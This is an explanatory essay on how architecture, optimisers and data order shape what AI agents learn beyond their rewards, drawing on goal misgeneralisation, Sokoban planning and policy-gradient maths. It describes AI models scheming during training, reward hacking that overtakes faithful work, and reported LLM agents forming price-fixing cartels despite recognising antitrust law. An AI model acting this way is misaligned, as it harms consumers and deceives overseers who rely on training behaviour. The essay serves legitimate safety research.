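# How Architecture and Training Shape the Inner Workings of AI Agents Beyond Their Objectives

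## What a training objective leaves undecided

A training objective is the score that training tries to improve, either a loss to reduce or a reward to increase. It measures what a machine learning system does, but often leaves open how the system does it, what it is aiming at, and what it will do when circumstances change. The network's design, the procedure that adjusts it, the data it learns from, and the order of that data then determine these things, mostly by accident. Researchers have begun to ask whether developers of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision, for instance by browsing, buying, or writing and running code) could use these factors deliberately to build in dispositions that no reward specifies. One example is resistance to collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of the people they are meant to serve.

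### How training produces an agent

An artificial neural network passes information through layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*, and the weights together determine how the network responds to a given input. The layout of units and connections is called the *architecture*. Most leading systems use the transformer architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the transformer's attention mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

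*Gradient descent* finds a network's weights, usually starting from random values. It runs the network on some examples, computes the loss, and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss (new weights = old weights − step size × gradient), and the process repeats, often millions of times. The rule that turns gradients into steps is the *optimiser*, and several are in common use. Because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, and a neural network's loss has many low points, different optimisers can end up at different ones, as Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*.

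A language model is trained in stages. In *pretraining*, as Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes, it learns to predict what comes next in a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. Anthropic points out that accurate prediction can require learning an algorithm, as a model needs long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

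In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries actions instead of copying examples. A grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule stored in the weights that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

### One reward, many policies

Training covers only some of the situations an agent could meet, and many policies that act the same in those situations act differently in others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this with two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which can both score well on the training data and still differ on other data. Which one training finds depends on the learning system's inductive biases and on chance.

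The standard demonstration is an older one that used small video-game agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (circulated in 2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

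An agent that only runs right will still bump into some coins, so a count of coins means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, compared its trained agent with a script that chose at random among three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the script in 55.50%. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it trained on (out of distribution). Its competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent, trained with a correct reward, that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary failure.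 When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot through the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties.

One fix is to train the agent on situations where the goals call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This requires changing little of the training data, but someone must first notice which two goals are hard to tell apart, and nobody has a full list of such goals for a general-purpose agent.

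Language models can show the same split, at least when researchers build them to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The resulting model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers, and the model came to act as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions under the two labels were identical and training never rewarded refusing B questions. The experiment shows that a model can fail this way while its training score rises, but not how often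 this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers planted both policies.

The same paper analyzes ties mathematically. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies with shares *w*ᵢ, and policy *i* earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks, so the mixture earns *J* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Let each share *w*ᵢ be proportional to exp(*η*ᵢ), where *η*ᵢ is an adjustable score. Following the gradient of *J* changes each score at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*). The shares of policies that earn less than the best eventually shrink toward zero. But if policies 1 and 2 tie for the best reward *r*\*, the gap between their scores changes at the rate (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r*\* − *J*), which is positive whenever policy 1 started ahead and some inferior policy still has a share. Policy 1's lead over policy 2 therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward.

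### Behaviour, cognitive pattern, computation

The coin concerns *behaviour in new situations*, which is the easiest of the undecided matters to observe: move the coin and watch.

The *cognitive pattern* behind a behaviour is harder to observe than the behaviour itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. A coding assistant may write working code to help the user, or to pass the tests that will grade the code. On an ordinary task with good tests, both motivations produce the same code. The post describes several quite different motivations that would all earn the highest possible reward in the same training process and would lead to different behaviour only later, in deployment.

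A training objective also leaves undecided which *internal computation* carries out a pattern. The post attributes motivations to a model to predict its decisions, without implying that the network contains a mechanism corresponding to each motivation. A model that reliably helps users might rely on many rules of thumb, or it might search through possible plans for the most helpful one, which would make it a learned optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that input-output behaviour cannot settle which it is. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well without searching for ways to do so.

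The coin agent was trained on a single reward, but its two parts learned different proxies for the coin. The actor picked the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been.

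A reward that scores only outputs cannot distinguish between two cognitive patterns that give the same outputs with the same probabilities in every training situation. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for output *y* in situation *x*. Training tries to raise the average of *R* over the training situations and the policy's outputs in them. This average does not depend on how the policy arrived at *y*, so the two patterns have equal averages whatever *R* is, even if the grader is flawless. To separate them, developers can add situations in which the patterns act differently, or make the score depend on something besides outputs, such as measurements taken inside the network.

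*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concludes that a model that learns from an evaluator's feedback may come to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator never made a mistake in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds that punishing misbehaviour may not help. A reward-seeking policy, which acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, can look identical to a well-meaning one while the grader is watching, so punishment may change only those beliefs.

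Two networks with the same outputs receive the same reward, but if their weights differ, the optimiser will usually change them in different ways at the next training step. Factors other than the reward therefore influence how training changes a network.

### Inductive bias

Those influences are called *inductive bias*, a learning system's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also proved that a learner without any such bias can do no better than memorise. A system therefore needs some bias to generalise, and the practical question is which bias it has.

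Networks trained on the same objective can learn different things, and architecture is the familiar reason. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, so it responds to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears. A plain multilayer network lacks this built-in assumption and needs more data to classify images. Starting weights can matter as much. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which specially prepared starting weights let a network learn new linguistic rules from 100 examples, where the same architecture otherwise needed about 20,000. In the paper's own experiments, on 430 models, such preparation shrank the performance differences between architectures and sometimes removed them, though every architecture did badly on tasks far from those used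 in the preparation. The optimiser affects how long the starting weights continue to matter. In the experiments of *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the widely used Adam family of optimisers erased the influence of the initial weights' scale more readily than plain stochastic gradient descent did.

Data fits awkwardly on this list because the strict definition contrasts inductive bias with data. But data from an earlier stage affects a later one through the starting weights, so the order of stages matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then, in many cases, a different one. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. When the two targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably.

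Sampling is the last source. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model produces during training, so a policy that never appears in the sampled outputs gets no reward, however good it is.

The direction of a bias is hard to predict. Two groups trained agents from pixels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and found opposite biases. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour when they met new objects. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

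### Collusion without an instruction to collude

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms the people or the market they are meant to serve. This definition deliberately leaves out intent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the word usually implies secrecy, and that it is hard to speak of intent in systems such as simple trading programs. Agents can also collude without being programmed to. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), two capable systems can collude simply because working together at people's expense makes their goals easier to reach. Economists' usual example is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

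The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulated business in which language models each manage a vending machine at a shared location, and it ranks them by the money they end up with. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in one such contest and the price of bottled water rose to $3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later model that recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but afterwards moved towards similar coordination anyway. It also broke 11 truces, so these cartels were not stable. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that bidding agents negotiated and enforced price floors even though their prompts did not suggest it. These reports do not identify the cause. The models had presumably read about cartels in pretraining,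 reinforcement learning may have favoured winning, and both could influence behaviour in a business contest.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the general problem in its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks which optimiser or architecture choices most strongly shift inductive bias towards helpful rather than deceptive behaviour. It also asks whether a model of training dynamics (how the weights change during training) could predict how sensitive the weights are to particular training data. The agenda says developers could ideally use such methods during reinforcement learning to prevent collusion. According to AISI, both problems have an existing literature, but the field still lacks a concise theory of how small training updates add up to large changes.

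## How architecture and the optimiser shape what forms inside a network

Training that rewards only results can still produce a network that plans. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues listed conditions under which they expected training to produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for good options. Their reasons were theoretical, because they expected this mainly in more advanced systems than existed then. Some of the conditions concern the task, and others concern the architecture or the procedure that adjusts the weights. Researchers have since examined one small game-playing agent closely enough to check several of these conditions.

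### When training should produce a learned optimiser

The main condition for a network to learn to search is a varied task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network gains nothing from searching there. Chess has too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and the strongest programs Hubinger and colleagues knew of looked ahead through possible moves. Searching at the moment of decision is easier because it only has to find a good action for the current situation, while training has to find rules of thumb that work in every situation.

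A small model makes this more precise. Suppose the task comes in *N* forms, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget *P* of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Let *x* be the number of bits of searching that the trained network does for itself on each occasion, and let *f*(*x*) be the part of the budget that goes into building a network able to do that. The rest of the budget goes into rules of thumb, spread over all *N* forms. Each form then benefits from a total of

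(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. One more bit of searching adds 1 to the total. It also removes *f*′(*x*)/*N*, where *f*′(*x*) is the cost of building in that extra bit. More searching therefore pays as long as *f*′(*x*) is smaller than *N*, and the more varied the task, the longer that remains true. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that a search procedure costs about the same to build however varied the task is.

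Pressure to compress also favours general procedures. A general procedure for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of every turn through one long maze, so training that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if it used only a single maze. People in the training data often plan, so a network that predicts them may need machinery for planning, which it could then reuse.

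Architecture also affects whether a learned optimiser forms. A lookup table that learns each answer separately can never be one. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, can store intermediate results and keep working with them. Limits on computation make a learned search less likely, because a search takes time whenever the network runs, while a rule of thumb is ready at once. Designers can also build a search procedure into the system, which reduces the benefit of learning one.

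Training must also be able to find the algorithm, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and nearly every step has to improve the score. A partly built search procedure may not improve it at all, so training could miss a complete one that would have scored best.

### Plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The game meets the 2019 account's condition of variety, since one standard training set holds 900,000 levels.

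The most studied agent uses an architecture called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three recurrent layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with two stores that each hold 32 numbers per square. The same small filters update every square. The layers run three times before each move, for nine sequential rounds of computation, and the memory carries over to the next move. Training is *model-free*, meaning the agent has no built-in game simulator for trying out moves, and the agent gets no explicit reward for planning.

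Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The right answer depends on moves the agent has not yet made. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent had already done most of the computation needed for the prediction. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

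A probe might also pick up information that the agent never uses, so the researchers altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's memory along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. Altering the plan for the agent's own path led it to solve the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Altering the plan for a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, and random patterns of similar size worked in at most 34%. The plans that the probes detect therefore help cause the agent's moves.

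The agent's plans improve when it has extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, which allowed 15 more passes through its layers, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. They also tested checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the first 50 million moves of training. Extra time reliably helped the agent solve more levels only after the representation of its plans had formed.

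A separate group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), trained its own DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. On levels where the first box could block the others, an agent without this extra time tended to push the box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent had also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle before a push it could not undo. Its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

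It was less clear whether this amounted to a search. In 2024 the same researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not compare several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they could find no such values. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where they found that they could read the plan without probes. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers at each square, taken across the whole board, and many channels mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. When the researchers repeatedly wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully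 explain the difference.

They then worked out from the weights how the agent builds a plan:

- Filters start short paths next to the boxes and the targets.
- Other filters extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase a dead end.
- Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

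Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers that act in an environment exist, and that this agent is one. The strength of a path works much like an estimate of its value, but it does not match the reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step during training, yet the path signals do not record length. The agent usually takes short routes because paths grow only a few squares in each round, so a short one connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

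The evidence for planning is strong, since two groups altered the agent's plans and saw its moves change. The label "learned optimiser" is more debatable, because the 2019 definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly, and part of this agent's objective exists only in the speed at which its paths grow. The agent is an unusually clear case of an architecture helping to produce a disposition, because although the reward favoured short routes, the agent's preference for them depends on how far a filter reaches in one round.

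Other architectures can plan too. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network that passes information through its layers without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 comparison also found a plan that drove a ResNet's moves. Their other main findings did not hold for the ResNet, but did hold for a recurrent network with a single layer, run once per move. Recurrence seems unnecessary for having a plan, though it matters for improving one over time. Board-shaped memory also suits a board game unusually well, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

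### Simplicity bias

A network can usually fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) gives the example of four-digit addition, where there are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could in principle give any of the possible sums as its answer to each remaining problem, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 different functions fit its training data perfectly. Practically all of these functions get most other sums wrong, yet real networks learn to solve problems they have not seen.

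Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on data held back from training. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data. In one example, the weights of such a network were close to those found by ordinary training, and the ordinarily trained network scored 98.5% on new data.

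The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to fit data with a simple function even when a complicated one would fit equally well. Part of the reason may be that a simple function leaves many weights free to vary without changing the output, so more settings of the weights produce it. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a test of this idea by Mingard and colleagues. They compared how likely gradient descent was to find a particular solution with how likely random weights that performed well were to give the same one. The two probabilities were fairly similar. If that holds widely, much of the bias comes from how the architecture turns random weights into functions, and the optimiser's exact route matters less.

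It is hard to tell from outside what is simple for a network to learn. According to Hubinger's talk, a model that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another always follows colour when the colours swap, unlike Brown and Young's maze agents. People also use "simple" to mean either short to describe or quick to compute. A general search is short to write down but slow to run. A bias towards short descriptions therefore favours learned optimisers, while a bias towards quick computation works against them, and real networks may well have both biases.

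### A formula for accuracy and complexity

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives simplicity an exact meaning. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior, a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and then shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data.

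Take one solution together with the weight settings close to it. For a large data set, the theory gives the approximation

*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the average loss per example at the solution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. All logarithms are natural. Lambda (*λ*) is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures complexity. It is low when the solution lies in a broad basin, where many nearby settings do almost as well. *F*, the *free energy*, is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight. That weight is the sum, over all settings in the region, of how well each fits the data times its prior probability. A region whose *F* is lower by *d* is *e*ᵈ times as probable. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log *n*.

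Suppose there are 1,000,000 examples, and that a simple solution with *λ* = 10 and a complex solution with *λ* = 15 have the same loss. The logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so the complex solution's *F* is higher by 5 × 13.8, or about 69. The simple solution is then about 10³⁰ times as probable. If the complex solution's loss is instead lower by 0.0001 per example, its *F* falls by 100 over the million examples. Its *F* is then about 31 lower than the simple solution's, so the complex solution is more probable.

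The amount of data determines which solution is favoured because the loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With these numbers, the complex solution is favoured above about 671,000 examples. Below that, the simple solution is favoured even though it fits slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case where the complex solution is the behaviour that developers intended and the simple one is a shortcut that usually agrees with it. A limited amount of training data might then lead to the shortcut even if the intended behaviour fits the data best.

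Gradient descent does not necessarily follow this calculation. A Bayesian learner weighs all settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the lowest *F* (the reachability problem). Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the standard theory assumes examples that do not depend on the learner, but an agent's actions influence which data it sees.

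Still, training and Bayesian learning sometimes behave alike. In a 2025 study described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated *λ*, then moved to one with a higher *λ* that had memorised the training tasks. A Bayesian learner would also move from the simpler solution to the more complex one as its data grew. This result supports using the theory as a guide, though it comes from one fairly simple task.

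### Whether repeated training runs agree

Hubinger's talk uses the term *high path dependence* for cases where small accidents early in training decide the result. A formula that ignores the path is of limited use in those cases. Under *low path dependence*, similar training runs reach much the same solution whatever happened at the start. The talk supports high path dependence with the example of the language model BERT, which researchers fine-tuned several times on the same data, sometimes getting models that generalised in completely different ways. Its evidence for low path dependence is that networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly on new problems for a long time and then settle on an exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

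The Sokoban agent fits that view. Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more networks trained from different random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the chance events in a training run). All four also had path channels, filters that extend paths, and competition between routes. Five runs is a small sample, but they match in mechanism as well as score, which is a much stricter test than matching in score alone.

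In language models, the training data can affect how consistent results are across random seeds. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to write plans. Probes could predict from the models' activations whether an action was permitted in the current situation, and they worked better on the middle and upper layers than on the lower ones. Of the training sets compared, plans based on random walks with extra exploration gave the most consistent results across seeds. Better coverage of the possible situations may make the results depend less on the seed. However, the probes show only that the information is present, and a model could have it without using it to plan.

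Much less is known about the optimiser's effect. The Sokoban studies stayed close to the original training procedure, so they cannot show whether a different optimiser would have produced the same planner. Optimisers in the Adam family tend to erase the scale of the starting weights, so the choice of optimiser might affect path dependence, but this does not show that it determines whether a planner forms.

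### The dispute over counting arguments

These questions matter most when a model's behaviour in training doesn't reveal its goals. In *deceptive alignment*, or *scheming*, a model behaves well in training in order to gain power or pursue some other goal later. Such a model earns the same reward as a sincerely helpful one, so which of the two emerges depends on inductive biases.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a counting argument for expecting scheming. A model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because playing along now is a good way to achieve it later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore do well in training. The strict version of the argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which says only that scheming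 deserves serious weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a model somewhat better than humans would do well in training largely as part of a bid for power, assuming that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained by current methods on long, varied real-world tasks.

Hubinger's version relies on more specific claims about training. It assumes tasks so demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its trainers want. Aligned and deceptive models then differ in how that understanding comes to control what they do. An aligned model needs either the right goal built in or an accurate pointer to it, which training has to refine over many steps that each bring less improvement. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, from which it can work out as it runs that it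 should do what its trainers want for now. Hubinger argues that this design is both compact and a short step from a model with crude goals, so it would be likely whether path dependence is high or low. However, the extra reasoning takes time, which a bias towards quick computation would penalise.

Belrose and Pope answer with the addition example. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same logic networks ought to overfit, but they do not. They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with a classic paradox in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random line is drawn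 across the circle from edge to edge. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Counting possible AI goals involves a similar choice about how to divide up the possibilities.

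Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal to count. Perhaps it just learns many habits, each suited to certain contexts, and people summarise these as a goal. Even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. They think a more powerful search would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. They also argue that real training is biased against schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue.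 Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger replied that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count programs. If some points lie on a straight line, only one function is that line, while countless others memorise the points. But a great many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves plenty of room for extra code that does nothing. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the line. A reply defending the essay said there was no reason to expect facts about idealised computer programs to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger acknowledged having no airtight proof that networks are likely to be deceptive, and said that many of the assumptions could be wrong.

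Belrose and Pope are right that simply counting functions fails, but their example does not show that training disfavours schemers, because a schemer would also get the unseen additions right. The opposing case needs real training to favour compact programs, or short paths to them, roughly as Hubinger supposes, and nobody has measured this for anything like a goal. Carlsmith's hazy argument assumes only that the bias is too poorly understood to rule schemers out, so it cannot support a precise probability. The 2026 post takes a similar middle position, that counting gives some evidence, but less the further it gets from how training works. It suggests that most of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, and yet evolution produces legs easily.

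The Sokoban agent weakens one of Belrose and Pope's reasons, since a small network with nine rounds of computation per move learned to plan dozens of steps ahead. But it resembles their picture in another respect, because its preference for short routes comes from how the whole planning process runs and has no separate place in the network where one could swap in a different preference.

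## How early tendencies survive reinforcement learning

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Training strengthens the habits that raise its reward and weakens those that lower it. Other differences in habit don't affect the reward. For example, a coding assistant might write working code to help the user or to pass the tests, and earn the same reward either way. In the analysis of such ties by Barzdukas and colleagues, training increases the lead of the more common of two equally rewarded policies.

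### The push on each action

Developers usually train language models with some version of the *policy gradient* method, which makes sampled actions more likely when they earn more than average. Take a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. It holds a score *θ*ᵢ for each action *i* and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*θ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*θ*ⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If action *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, the average reward is *J* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ.

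Training moves each score in the direction that raises *J*. A small increase in *θ*ᵢ makes action *i* more likely, at the rate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and makes every other action *j* less likely, at the rate *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. Multiplying each change by the reward of the action concerned and adding them up gives

∂*J*/∂*θ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*)

The push on an action is therefore its probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward. Probability matters because the model learns from the actions it takes, so more common actions supply more of the examples.

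Suppose three actions earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so the pushes are:

- 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 on the first action
- 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06 on the second
- 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24 on the third

A step of size 1 adds these numbers to the scores. The ratio between the first two probabilities is multiplied by exp(0.18 − 0.06), or about 1.13, so the first action goes from 3 times as likely as the second to about 3.38 times. The two actions are equally good, and the first action's score rose more only because the policy already took it more often. Its lead grows again at the next step.

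Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such a lead keeps growing by tracking the quantity *v*ᵢ = exp(−*θ*ᵢ), which shrinks as an action's score rises. For two actions with the same reward, the difference between their *v*s stays constant. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, the *v*s in the example start at 3.33 and 10, a difference of 6.67. When the first has fallen to 0.5, the second is 7.17, and the first action is about 14 times as likely as the second. The policy then takes the first action 91% of the time, the second 6% and the third 3%. The second action's probability rises from 10% to a little over 12% before falling to 6%, even though no action earns a higher reward.

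The optimiser is partly responsible for this. The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how much the scores change, while an alternative called the *natural gradient* measures it by how much the probabilities change. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under the natural gradient, the ratio between equally good policies stays constant. The example would then end with the two actions at 75% and 25%. Neither rule describes a large network exactly, because its actions share the same weights and an update to one can change the others. But the comparison shows that two optimisers can lead to different probabilities for equally good actions, even with the same reward and starting point.

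### When a worse action grows first

A head start can also outweigh a difference in reward, at least for a while. The research group Geodesic gives the example of a model that can complete a task faithfully or engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward without doing the intended task. The model can solve only 80% of the tasks faithfully, whereas the hack always works, so faithful work earns 0.8 on average and hacking earns 1. Suppose the model starts out working faithfully 30% of the time, hacking 1% of the time and failing the other 69%. Its average reward is then 0.25.

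| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful work | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| Hacking | 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.1725 |

Hacking has the larger advantage, but the model does it so rarely that faithful work gets an update 22 times as large. With a step size of 1, the probability of faithful work passes 90% after about a dozen steps. The probability of hacking falls during those steps and eventually reaches about 0.1%.

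But as faithful work takes over, the average reward rises to about 0.8, and faithful work loses nearly all of its advantage. Hacking still earns 0.2 more than the average, so its score keeps rising, though very slowly because the model hardly ever does it. In this example, hacking overtakes faithful work after roughly 6,000 steps, going from 10% to 90% in fewer than 100 steps. A developer who tested the model after 1,000 steps would have found less hacking than at the start and no sign that it would later take over.

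In this model, training eventually settles on the best-rewarded action if every action starts with a nonzero probability. A good starting point only delays hacking, although the delay may be longer than the training run. To prevent hacking permanently, the developer would have to change the reward so that hacking no longer gets the highest reward.

### What small batches change

The calculation so far uses exact averages. Real training estimates them from a small group of sampled outputs, so chance matters much more. In Geodesic's version, the push on an action is its share of the sample times the difference between its reward and the sample's average reward, so an action that doesn't appear in the sample gets no push.

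If the model hacks 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight outputs contain no hack. But if a group contains one hack, two faithful attempts and five failures, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 respectively, the average reward is 0.325 and the push on hacking is 0.084. That is about 11 times the exact figure and not far below the push of 0.119 on faithful work. After such a sample the model hacks more often, which makes hacks more likely in the next samples.

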